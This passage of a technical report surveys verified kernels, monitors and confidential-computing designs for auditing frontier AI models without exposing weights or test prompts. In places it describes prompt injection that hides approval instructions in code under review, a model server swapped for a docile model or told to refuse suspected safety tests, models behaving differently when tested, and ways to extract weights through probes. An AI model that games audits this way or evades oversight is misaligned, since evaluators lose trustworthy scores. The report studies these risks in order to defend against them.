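| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
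| Is its cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The agent rejected every wrong paper. In an audit of Rowstron's own draft, it also found that the code lacked the question limits described in the text.

The last three questions do not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, which would be right only if the total included the first two questions. On cryptography, the answers for five repositories switched directly between yes and no.

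Rowstron also gave the code and questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the files. Its answers matched the agent's on the first two questions, but 11 of its answers to the others differed. In one repository that the agent had judged complete, Gemini CLI found source files with no working code. Both systems used Gemini models, so they may share mistakes that this comparison would miss. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but an audit would still need a measured error rate for its own questions.

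Some audits could also reveal more than the 80-bit limit. Seven of the 21 audits with the right paper used more than 40 questions in total, at two bits per answer. The largest used 54, which could reveal 108 bits.

### Why the model's judgement joins the trusted base

The owner of bad code can hide a comment in it that tells the agent to approve the code. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot reliably prevent this attack, known as prompt injection, and relies on the signed record as evidence afterwards. But the detailed record is encrypted for the owner, the party that would have cheated, so the outside party might need a court order to see it.

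Rowstron used two formal verification tools, TLA+ and Tamarin, to check properties such as the integrity of the record and the identity of the agent. The checks would hold whether or not the model's verdict was correct.

Proving that the verdict is correct would require a precise definition of correctness. Such a definition is easy to write for multiple-choice answers, but harder for "meaningful help with a weapon" because people have to interpret the words and may disagree. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic for this reason and that nobody can fully prove them.

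Testing can provide evidence about a model's judgement, but an adversary can look for inputs that the tests missed. An open-weight model makes this easier because the adversary can practise on an identical copy. Keeping the weights secret makes the attack harder, but then the parties cannot fully inspect the model they are trusting.

The risk is greater when the model can return free text. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that a model in an enclave can still reveal its private inputs in its answers. Their system trains the model to resist attempts to extract secrets and uses a monitor to rephrase suspicious outputs. They report negligible leakage in their tests and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on other tasks. But the parties must then trust the training and the monitor to keep secrets, and both are much harder to review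 than a filter that allows only four words.

An audit harness should therefore treat a judging model as test content and confine it like any other scoring code. A mistake by the model can then produce a false score but cannot release the weights. A model can also review hidden code as an extra precaution, provided the sandbox still confines the code if the model misses something.

### Expressive power and ease of review

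| Design | Tests it can express | What protects the weights | Work for each new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list for Python | Most tests that use approved libraries | The checker, Python, every approved operation and the output gate | Read the visible code and approve it |
| Small test language | Single questions with simple scoring | A short interpreter and the output gate | Read a few lines |
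| Python inside WebAssembly | Most tests that fit in the sandbox | The WebAssembly runtime, two host calls and the output gate | None for the weights; check the scoring code for the result |
| Confined language model as judge | Questions about meaning | Its sandbox and the output gate | Measure how often the model is wrong |

Tests written in a small language are easy to understand, and if the harness runs the language's interpreter inside WebAssembly, nobody has to understand them to protect the weights. The interpreter would then be test content, so the evaluator could add follow-up questions to the language without changing the core. Anyone who wanted to understand the score would still have a short program to read.

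## Isolating components with verified kernels and security monitors

WebAssembly suits scoring code, but it cannot confine an agent test that needs a full Linux system. It also cannot confine the model server, a large native program that drives graphics processors through machine-code libraries. The core can confine such programs with the processor's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. A kernel sets up those tables, so both parties have to trust it, and in existing harnesses that kernel is usually Linux.

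In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. A microkernel is far smaller than Linux because it keeps only the functions that need the processor's privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. By the same rule, a kernel of that size would still contain 10 to 36 bugs, so seL4's developers proved its code correct.

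### Separating components with capabilities

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability, which is a token that refers to that object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel keeps these tokens in its own memory, where programs cannot forge or alter them.

Linux mostly checks who is making a request against a list of permissions. This allows one program to trick another into misusing the second program's permissions, a problem known as the confused deputy. For example, test code might direct a logging service to write its log over the release policy. If the service has permission to write to the policy, Linux allows the write. On seL4, the test code would have to supply a capability for the destination, and it has none for the policy.

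When seL4 starts, it gives capabilities for all free memory to one initial program. That program turns the memory into page tables, threads and channels, and passes capabilities for them to the other components. It can revoke these capabilities later. LionsOS, an open-source operating system for seL4, fixes all components and channels in advance. An audit harness could do the same and include the list of components and channels in the measured image.

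The running example could have four components:

```
      network driver
            |
            |  encrypted packages in, signed record out
            |
          core ------------------ model server
            |    prompts in, answers out
            |
            |  prompts and result out, answers in
            |
       test content
```

The lines are the only channels. The model server and the test content hold no capabilities for each other's memory or for the network driver, so anything they send must go through the core. Designers could also divide the core so that a bug in the part that relays prompts could not expose the signing key.

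The model server could keep its usual Linux and graphics driver by running in a virtual machine, which seL4 isolates like any other component. Drivers written for seL4 can be short. According to Heiser, the driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines in the seL4-based LionsOS, compared with 4,775 in Linux.

The kernel enforces the permitted channels but does not inspect the data sent through them. If a bug made the core send weights to the network driver, seL4 would deliver them, so both parties still have to review the core.

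### What the seL4 proofs cover

The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, which rules out buffer overflows, crashes and similar faults. Two more proofs, about isolation, show that a component cannot change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without authorisation.

NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 originated, calls the confidentiality result intransitive noninterference. Under this rule, information may go from A to B and from B to C even if A is not allowed to send it directly to C. An audit needs this because the test result must reach the network only through the core.

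The proofs differ by processor. The table follows the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, with newer results from *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The compiled-code column comes from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code matches the C code | Proofs include hosting virtual machines |
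|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Functional correctness only |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD (x86-64) | Yes | No | No | No |

Where the compiled code has its own proof, nobody has to trust the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long. All the proofs apply to a kernel running on a single core. Work on a multicore version is under way.

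The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The proofs assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the management of caches all work as specified. They also assume that no device corrupts memory by writing to it directly, and a graphics processor has direct access to memory. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict which memory a device reaches, but none of the verified configurations covers it. The 2013 confidentiality theorem required direct memory access and device interrupts to be off, which would rule out a normal graphics driver.

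The proofs also don't cover timing, so information could still leak between components through the processor's shared caches. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests in which x86 and Arm chips had no way to clear some of this shared state, so some timing channels could not be closed. Sison and colleagues are extending seL4's proofs to cover protection against timing channels.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in the proved code since 2009, but faults do appear in the code that the proofs assume is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical cache-management flaw that let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel, even in verified 32-bit Arm configurations. It also fixed a flaw that let one program's register value carry over to another. Developers audited more of the unproved code for the next release,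 and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

The first functional-correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs now exceed a million lines. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification would take about four times the work. This is a strong reason to keep everything else out of the kernel.

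### Running seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine

seL4 has no verified configuration for a confidential virtual machine. Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines run on x86-64 processors, for which seL4 has only the functional-correctness proof. If a harness ran on one of these machines, the kernel's C code would match its specification, but there would be no proof that the specification keeps the weights and prompts apart.

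The model server's virtual machine would add another risk, because seL4's support for hosting virtual machines on x86 is unverified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a defect in this support that could crash the kernel. Version 16 fixed a worse one that let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it together run arbitrary code in the kernel, even though seL4 is designed to keep the managing program from doing such harm.

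A port would also need new code to start up as a confidential guest and to share some memory with the host for storage and networking. The existing proofs would probably still hold for the unchanged parts of the kernel, but someone would have to extend them to cover the new parts. 64-bit Arm looks like the better starting point, because seL4 has all its security proofs there and can host virtual machines in a configuration those proofs cover. Arm also has its own design for confidential virtual machines, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

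seL4 could also run beneath the virtual machines, in place of the host's usual hypervisor. The company Neutrality is building a cloud platform called Atoll this way, and says it offers a mathematical proof of isolation between customers. An audit would still need attestation to show that Atoll was running, and memory encryption to protect the secrets from an operator with physical access.

### Komodo's smaller proof

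A security monitor has a narrower job than a kernel. It runs at a high privilege level and protects certain memory, while an ordinary operating system handles everything else. Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) built Komodo, a verified monitor that provides enclaves like those of Intel's SGX in software on Arm processors.

Komodo's code is 2,710 lines long, with 18,655 lines of proof. Reviewers also have to trust 4,446 lines of specification, which include a model of the processor and a program that prints the final assembly code. The project took about two person-years, including six person-months to let enclaves change their memory use while running. Intel had specified this feature for SGX three years earlier but had not yet shipped it. Ferraiuolo and colleagues use this example to argue that verified software can evolve faster than hardware.

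They proved that the code meets its specification and that it protects enclaves' integrity and confidentiality. The confidentiality proof compares two runs. Let *s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ mean that two states of the machine look the same to an attacker, and suppose that a call to the monitor changes *s*₁ to *s*₁′ and *s*₂ to *s*₂′. In its basic form, the theorem is

*s*₁ ≈ *s*₂ ⇒ *s*₁′ ≈ *s*₂′

If the first two states differ only in an enclave's secrets, the attacker learns nothing about those secrets from the call. But a useful enclave has to reveal something, so the proof allows a few narrow exceptions, including the value an enclave returns when it exits and the type of interruption that stops it.

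The theorem guarantees that an enclave is protected from outsiders, but not that a malicious enclave is confined. Komodo's enclaves can write to memory they share with the operating system, and the proof assumes they do not put secrets there. An audit harness could not make this assumption about test code, so its monitor would have to forbid the shared memory.

Entering and leaving a Komodo enclave took 738 processor cycles, compared with about 7,100 in earlier measurements of SGX on a faster chip. A program that signs documents ran as fast in an enclave as in an ordinary Linux process. But the prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, which could not isolate the protected memory or produce a hardware attestation, so it gave no practical security. Komodo's monitor and enclaves also use only one processor core.

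A small core can be unsafe even if people can read it. The team's first, unverified version had only about 950 lines, yet it contained critical security bugs. One function created an enclave from two empty pages of memory. It checked that each page was free, but not that the two pages were different. The developers discovered the mistake only when they tried to prove the function correct.

### Dividing a confidential virtual machine from within

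AMD's SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine. VeriSMo, a verified security module, runs at the most privileged level and shields trusted code from the rest of the guest. An audit core could use the same arrangement, with Linux and the model server at a lower level. Linux could then crash the audit but could not read the core's keys.

Erebor, which runs on Intel machines, creates sandboxes inside a confidential virtual machine for code that has to process secrets but might leak them, such as the model server and test code. Gramine-TDX replaces Linux with a smaller kernel, which leaves less code to review. But Komodo's first version shows that careful review is not enough, even for a small kernel.

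These designs are hard to combine. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that VeriSMo and a similar system, Veil, both need AMD's most privileged level, so a machine cannot run both. Intel's equivalent feature allows only three partitions besides the one that controls them. An audit needs both kinds of protection at once, one for the weights and one for the prompts.

Tyche itself provides both through one monitor. The monitor is written in Rust, runs directly on the hardware, and divides the machine into domains. Each domain holds capabilities for memory, processor cores and devices, and can create further domains within it. In the main example, a user controls a confidential virtual machine that contains an enclave with a company's language model. The enclave hides the weights from the user, and the surrounding virtual machine stops the model from leaking the user's prompts. The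 same setup works for an audit, with an evaluator in place of the user.

In this set-up, the model ran only 2% slower than on ordinary Linux. Tyche's attestation shows which resources each domain has to itself and which it shares, so the parties can check the boundaries, but not whether the monitor enforces them correctly. Tyche runs on standard x86 processors without memory encryption, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. A developer could use it to confine an evaluator's code on the developer's own machines, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer not to tamper with the hardware.

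### Controlling the channels between virtual machines

*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents MICA, a system that keeps each party's code in a separate confidential virtual machine and restricts the connections between the machines. MICA extends the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm's CCA. Each machine has a policy that states which others it may share memory with and whether it may communicate with the host. The firmware connects two machines only if their policies are compatible.

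A policy can also restrict where a machine's communication partners send data. In an audit, the evaluator could require that its prompts go only to the core, that the core pass them only to the model server, and that the model server have no channel to the host. A joint attestation covers all three machines and their policies, so the evaluator can check the whole route before sending a prompt.

MICA prevents the guest operating systems from leaking secrets over these channels. Even if the developer controlled every line of Linux in the model server's machine, that machine would have no permitted way to send data out. The evaluator still has to trust the core, and the score still depends on the model server running the right model. MICA also does not protect against timing channels.

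The extension adds 7% to the trusted code. Starting a machine takes 2–4% longer, loading the policies takes about 1.5 seconds, and jointly attesting three machines takes about 0.6 seconds. These delays are negligible for an audit that lasts minutes or hours. But the existing trusted code is large. Liu and colleagues count 33,000 lines in Arm's manager for confidential virtual machines and half a million in the monitor beneath it. Al Sadi and colleagues checked their policy language with the modelling tool Alloy, which gives much less assurance than a proof of the firmware would.

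MICA currently works only on Arm's CCA, and its designers leave support for Intel's TDX to future work. An audit of a large model would also need a confidential connection to GPUs, which Al Sadi and colleagues describe as available mainly on certain models.

### Isolation by the Rust compiler

Hardware isolation slows programs because the processor has to switch modes whenever a program calls the kernel. On a Raspberry Pi 3, using one kernel object in seL4 takes 379 cycles, including 139 for switching modes. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) avoids the switch by putting the kernel and its isolated components in one address space and relying on Rust to keep them apart. A Rust reference to an object serves as the capability, and the compiler rejects code that would forge one. Kernel operations are 1.9 times as fast as seL4's on average, and communication between components is 8 to 22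 times as fast.

SafeL4 requires everyone to trust the Rust compiler and its core libraries. Components also have to avoid Rust's `unsafe` features, so an existing model server would not qualify. SafeL4 can run programs in other languages, but only in a separate user space.

The extra speed would barely help an audit. Even if each of the 2,000 prompts needed 100 kernel operations, seL4 would take about 76 million cycles to perform them, less than a tenth of a second. Saving that time would not justify trusting an entire compiler. Atmosphere, another Rust microkernel in Xu and colleagues' comparison, may be more useful to designers of an audit core because it has machine-checked proofs of functional correctness and memory safety.

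| System | Software to trust | Evidence that it works | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000–12,000 lines | Proofs that vary by processor | 379 cycles to use a kernel object |
| Komodo | 2,710 lines of code and 4,446 of specification | Proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality | 738 cycles to enter and leave an enclave |
| Tyche | A monitor in Rust | Rust's memory safety; attestation of the boundaries | 2% for a language model |
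| MICA | Arm's firmware plus 7% | A checked model of the policy language | 2–4% longer start-up; seconds of preparation |
| safeL4 | A kernel in Rust, the compiler and core libraries | Rust's type system | Kernel operations 1.9 times as fast as seL4's |

No system in the table offers both hardware memory encryption and a complete proof of isolation on today's Intel or AMD machines. VeriSMo comes closest because it is designed for AMD's confidential virtual machines. Tyche's example most resembles an audit, and seL4 on 64-bit Arm has the strongest proofs. A practical core might start with a VeriSMo-like module and add seL4-style components as the proofs for confidential virtual machines improve.

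### Firmware, microcode and the maker's keys

Every kernel and monitor depends on the processor, its microcode (the low-level instructions inside the chip) and the chip maker's security firmware. Designers of an audit harness can choose which chip to use but cannot make these parts smaller.

*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) traces what an attestation depends on. On AMD chips, a separate security processor signs the report with a key that AMD certifies through two higher keys. The signing key is either tied to the individual chip or derived from a seed that AMD keeps for a particular cloud provider. On Intel chips, the TDX module prepares the report and an SGX enclave signs it, so anyone who relies on TDX also relies on SGX.

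A verified kernel helps only if the attestation covers it. AMD's launch measurement typically covers only the virtual machine's start-up firmware. Unless that firmware also checks the kernel against a measured hash, an operator could replace the verified kernel without changing the attestation report. Eisoldt and colleagues also found that all the major cloud providers control critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in the attestation process.

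Researchers have begun to apply formal methods to this layer. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) models AMD's design and checks that it protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Das works at AMD. The model includes encrypted registers and the checks that stop a hypervisor from swapping or replaying memory pages, but it leaves out AMD's newer protection for connected devices, which would matter for graphics processors.

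The team built the model from AMD's published specification, so the result does not show that the chips or their firmware follow the design. This difference matters in practice. Weerasena and colleagues cite a Google review of Intel's TDX that examined 81 possible ways to attack it and confirmed 10 security flaws. Google's testing also uncovered critical vulnerabilities in AMD's technology.

Komodo suggests that chip makers could reduce this risk by keeping memory encryption and the root keys in hardware and moving the complicated rules for managing enclaves into a small verified program. Researchers could then inspect those rules, and the chip maker could correct them without selling new chips. But only the chip maker can make this change, and the company would still control the keys.

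Even a correct design can fail against attacks that its designers excluded. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers have extracted information from SGX enclaves through caches, page faults and speculative execution, and that no patch can fully fix some of the hardware flaws. Side-channel and physical attacks have also succeeded against current chips, so the machine's location matters. If the developer hosts the audit, the party with the most to gain from reading the prompts has physical access to the hardware that protects them. A neutral data centre would reduce that risk, though both sides would then have to trust its staff.

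## Keeping the model server outside the core

A kernel or monitor can put the model server in its own compartment, but the parties still have to decide what may go in and out. The server needs the weights, the prompts and a GPU, and it has to return answers. It does not need a network connection or storage that persists after the audit.

Some services include the model server in the trusted core. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service that runs the inference server inside the hardware boundary, next to customers' prompts. The attestation it describes therefore measures the server too, so the parties have new code to review after every server update. Edgeless Systems, which develops confidential-computing software, considers regular review of this code impractical because it comes from outside projects such as vLLM and Triton and changes often.

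Another option is a server that rarely changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sketches a generic loader that receives both a model's architecture and its weights as encrypted data, so one program can run many models. All parties can read the loader's source code because it contains no secrets. This would suit a developer whose model runs on public code. But Gemini used proprietary operations in the 2026 pilot, and other leading developers probably have similar code. For such developers, the harness has to confine a program that the evaluator cannot read.

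### A server with one way out

Edgeless built such a harness, Continuum, for ordinary customers. As NVIDIA describes it, a confidential virtual machine runs a minimal operating system, and the inference code runs inside an adapted version of gVisor, Google's sandbox. The sandbox handles the code's system calls in its own kernel and blocks network traffic. The code can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy, which decrypts each prompt and encrypts each answer. An audit core could take the proxy's place. This design confines the server but doesn't make the trusted software small, because the parties would still have to trust the operating system, gVisor and the GPU driver.

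*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter limits. A program that can make system calls can leak a prompt by writing it to a file, or covertly through the arguments or frequency of its calls. Erebor's monitor therefore blocks system calls from the sandbox altogether, and a library inside the sandbox provides files, threads and memory management. Programs that included language-model inference ran 4.5% to 13.2% slower than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. But Erebor supports only ordinary processors and does not cover leaks through timing and shared hardware.

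Citadel++, described in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024), uses a similar approach for training. It sandboxes a model owner's secret training code so that the code cannot send out other people's data.

The server may also keep copies of the prompts, since each request passes through parsers, templates and caches that could store one. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports recovering plaintext prompts from the memory of ordinary serving software after it had answered them, and finding similar failures in persistent storage. The core should give the server only temporary files in encrypted memory, and reset the GPU when the enclave shuts down. It should also withhold the server's error logs, which could contain prompts. If the server crashes on a prompt, the developer may learn only that it crashed, and will have to reproduce the fault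 with invented prompts.

A ban on network connections works only if the model fits in one machine. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of the largest models to need clusters with encrypted connections, so parts of the server would have to communicate over a network. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) puts the sandbox's controls on a separate programmable network device. The device lets out only encrypted traffic in a regular pattern, so its timing and volume reveal little. Because the device shares no processor with the confined software, it also avoids many side channels. IOValve has run batch inference, which is close to what an audit needs, with marginal overhead.

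Using a GPU adds to the trusted computing base. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives signed measurements. The software compares these with reference values from one Nvidia service and uses another to check whether Nvidia has revoked any certificates. The parties therefore have to trust the GPU and its firmware, Nvidia's keys, both services, and the driver. The driver is the most difficult of these because data travels to the GPU through a buffer that the host can read. The driver normally encrypts the data first, but a malicious driver could leave prompts there in plaintext. So the developer cannot be free to supply any driver it likes, and the core or another reviewed component has to control the buffer. With several GPUs, the parties also have to trust the links between them.

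### What confinement secures

Confinement protects the evaluator's prompts even if the developer wrote the server to steal them, because the server has no direct way to send them out. It also protects the developer's weights. A crafted prompt might exploit a bug and take over the server, but the server could then send the weights only to the core, where the output gate limits what leaves.

The score has no such protection. The server could answer from a more docile model instead of the one whose weights the core hashed. It could also use the right model but add a hidden instruction to refuse anything that looks like a safety test. The hash *h*_W in the signed record should therefore cover the developer's whole package, including the server. An investigator could then check later which software had run, though this would not prevent the deception.

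Erebor assumes that a service gives correct answers, partly because customers can compare several providers. An audit cannot make this assumption, because only the developer has the model, and the developer benefits from a good score. The audit therefore needs other methods to detect false answers.

A confined server can also deliberately fail certain prompts so that the published score encodes a little information about the questions. The release policy determines how much. Like test code, the server can also signal through timing, which a developer who runs the data centre could observe. The core could hide the total running time by always releasing the result at a fixed hour, but changes in power use during the audit would remain visible.

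### How the channel widens as tests go deeper

Many evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they can send text to a model and read its replies. Brundage and colleagues describe deeper access as highly limited in practice. Evaluators want deeper access partly because models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to counter this, particularly when the model's written reasoning contains no mention of the test.

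*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels: black-box, grey-box and white-box. Grey-box access adds limited internal information to black-box access, such as token probabilities. White-box access adds full activations, gradients (how the output responds to small changes) and fine-tuning (further training). The paper matches these levels to the EU Code of Practice's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" standards.

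The core handles more data on the channel at each level. Suppose the running example's model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token, and chooses among 128,000 possible tokens. The 2,000 answers contain 100,000 tokens in total, and each number takes 2 bytes.

| Test | What crosses the channel | Data from the server | What the core has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and answers | About 400 KB | Length of messages |
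| Token probabilities | A number for every possible next token | Up to 26 GB | How many probabilities the test may see |
| Activations | Numbers from inside the model | Up to 131 GB | Which layers and tokens the test may read |
| Interventions | Changes to the internals, and their effects | Up to 131 GB per repetition | Which changes the test may make |
| Agent tests | Text, over many more turns | Depends on the number of turns | Access to tools and other machines |

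The activations would take up almost as much space as the 140 GB of weights. They do not need to leave the enclave, because the test code can analyse them in its sandbox and submit one number. But the developer then depends more on the sandbox and the output gate.

Even token probabilities reveal something about a model's design. The model computes a raw score for every token as

ℓ = *Wh*

where *h* is a list of *d* numbers from the last layer and *W* is a fixed matrix. However many answers the evaluator collects, the lists of scores ℓ vary in at most *d* independent directions. Someone with more than *d* such lists can therefore work out *d*, the width of the model. In the example *d* is 8,192, and the audit produces 100,000 lists. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research that used token probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture.

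Interventions carry data in the other direction. In steering, for example, the evaluator adds a vector *v* to a layer's activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If *v* represents the model's awareness of being tested, subtracting it may show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to find latent risks.

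But interventions can also expose the weights. Suppose the test may choose the input *x* to one matrix *W* inside the model and read the exact output *Wx*. If *x* is 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the output is the first column of *W*. If *W* has 8,192 columns, 8,192 such requests would reveal every weight in it. The core can reduce this risk by restricting where the test may write and read, but more complicated combinations of requests could have the same effect, so the output gate still has to stop the weights from leaving.

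The developer's server also supplies the activations, and it can falsify them as easily as text. White-box access gives the evaluator stronger evidence only if the activations come from the model under test.

### A standard interface for the model's internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, combines confidential computing with two new parts. An Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would give evaluators standard ways to examine a model's internal signals without revealing its raw parameters, and a governed exit path would limit how much they could extract. The proposal also describes three ways to deploy the system. Each distributes trust differently among the participants, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

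In a divided harness, the interface would sit on the channel between the test content and the model server. The exit path would be the output gate. The test code could send short requests such as these:

```
read(prompt=17, layer=40, token=last)
add(prompt=17, layer=40, vector=v, strength=2)
```

The core could check each request against a list of permitted layers and operations without interpreting the model. This would be much safer than letting the evaluator run its own code inside the server, where that code could read the weights directly. The core would also have to record every intervention, because a score from a steered model does not describe the model that customers use.

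According to the proposal, the underlying confidential-computing technology is ready for production. The instrumentation layer is still a design that needs to be implemented and tested. The claim that it protects the parameters therefore needs evidence, especially against evaluators who combine many permitted requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a more general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented.

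### The GLM-5.1 trial

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of this approach with Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves. Pour Demain's design lets evaluators capture activations, steer the model, compute gradients for its inputs, and see which of its specialised subnetworks handle each token. Access and export controls restrict and monitor what evaluators take away. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the trial demonstrated the tools for examining the model and the access-control and governance layer.

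The weights of GLM-5.1 are public, so the trial put no developer's secrets at risk. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. Its roughly 744 billion parameters would take up nearly 1,500 GB at 16 bits each, so the trial presumably used a version with fewer bits per parameter.

The trial used vLLM as the model server, with vllm-lens, an open-source plug-in from the UK's AI Security Institute. The plug-in attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Tinfoil's design requires both parties to agree on the whole workload, so vLLM and the plug-in are part of the trusted computing base. The trial showed that the tools work in an enclave, but it did not test whether a small core could confine them.

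McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing made the instrumented model 33% to 38% slower. The slowdown for GLM-5.1 was 33.4%. The higher figure and the times below come from another set of runs, for which they do not name the model.

| Way of running the model | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
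| One operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

Most of the slowdown occurs because vllm-lens turns off CUDA Graphs. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. vLLM normally uses CUDA Graphs to record the whole sequence once and replay it with a single instruction per token. A replay would skip the plug-in's Python hooks, so vllm-lens turns recording off, and the processor has to send each operation separately. In confidential mode the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but encryption slows communication between the processor and the GPU, so each additional message adds delay.

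In the middle row, running one operation at a time without vllm-lens already produced a 33.1% slowdown, so the hooks account for only a few percentage points. Keeping CUDA Graphs for the layers that the evaluator does not examine could recover some of the lost speed, but the vllm-lens developers would have to add this.

The percentages also understate how much looking inside the model slows it down. Turning off CUDA Graphs made the model about 3.6 times slower even without confidential computing. With confidential mode and vllm-lens, it took almost five times as long as an ordinary server. This would be expensive for a service with many customers, but an evaluator running 2,000 prompts could probably accept it.

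Other measurements of confidential GPUs vary widely. Schambach and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200 lost 63% of its throughput when handling one request at a time, and 35% with batches of 64. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured only a low single-digit percentage loss on Nvidia's newer B200 with correctly configured software. Phala reports losses of 13% to 22% on the still faster B300 for models that use all their parameters for every token. Phala, too, attributes the loss to moving data, explaining that faster chips shorten the computation but not the encrypted transfers, which therefore take a larger share of the time. Tinfoil (2026) found no earlier public benchmarks for this generation of chips when it published its own. An audit can reduce the loss by sending its prompts in large batches, since none needs an immediate answer.

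### Agent tests and their extra machines

In an agent test, a model must complete a task with tools, such as finding and repairing a fault in a program. The model server still exchanges only text with the core, but the model's text now contains commands, which need a computer to run on.

Evaluators have isolated model-written code since early tests of programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI ran this code in gVisor, behind a firewall that blocked all connections except those needed to control the experiment. *SandboxEval* (2025) examines whether the environments used to test language models are suitable for running untrusted code.

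In an audit, the virtual machine that runs the model's tools should be separate from both the model server and the scoring code. If it shared memory with the server, a program that the model wrote could read the weights. If it shared files with the scoring code, the model could change its own score. The harness therefore needs a compartment for the server, another for the program that directs and scores the test, and at least one virtual machine for the tools. The core connects them and starts a fresh copy of the tool machine for each task, so that nothing from one task can affect the next.

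The tool machine can run a full Linux system without making the core much larger. A flaw in that system could invalidate the test, but it could not expose the weights unless the isolation beneath it also failed. However, the core needs code to create virtual machines, divide memory among them and reset them, which a harness for single questions can leave out.

The tool machine cannot have an open internet connection, because the model could use it to send out the task files. An evaluator who wants to test web browsing or cyberattacks has to put copies of the websites or target computers inside the enclave. Some tests depend on live services that nobody can copy, and this kind of harness cannot run those tests without giving up the evaluator's secrecy.

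## Limiting what the results can reveal

However well the core confines the test code and the model server, it has to release a result, and hostile code can hide secrets in that result. If the test code submits 1,640, the model may have passed 1,640 tests, or the code may have found a way to read the weights and encoded a few bits of them in the number. The output gate cannot distinguish these cases, so it can only limit how much information any result could carry.

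### Why an audit has to break non-interference

The strictest rule for keeping a secret inside a program is non-interference. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, explains that a program obeys it if its public outputs are independent of its secret inputs. If *f* is the audit, T the tests, and W and W′ any two models' weights, non-interference for the weights means that

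*f*(W, T) = *f*(W′, T)

Every model would then get the same score. Smith's examples of systems that have to break the rule are an election, which publishes a tally of secret votes, and a password checker, which reveals to an intruder that a guess was wrong.

The usual way to limit what results reveal is declassification, the deliberate, rule-bound release of information derived from a secret. In an audit harness, the release policy contains the rule and the output gate applies it. Everything else an outsider can observe, such as network traffic and error messages, should still obey non-interference as far as possible. Checking the program's machine code, as Deflection and /CONFIDENTIAL do, can force data to leave by an approved route, but secrets can still leave by that route.

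### How many bits a result can carry

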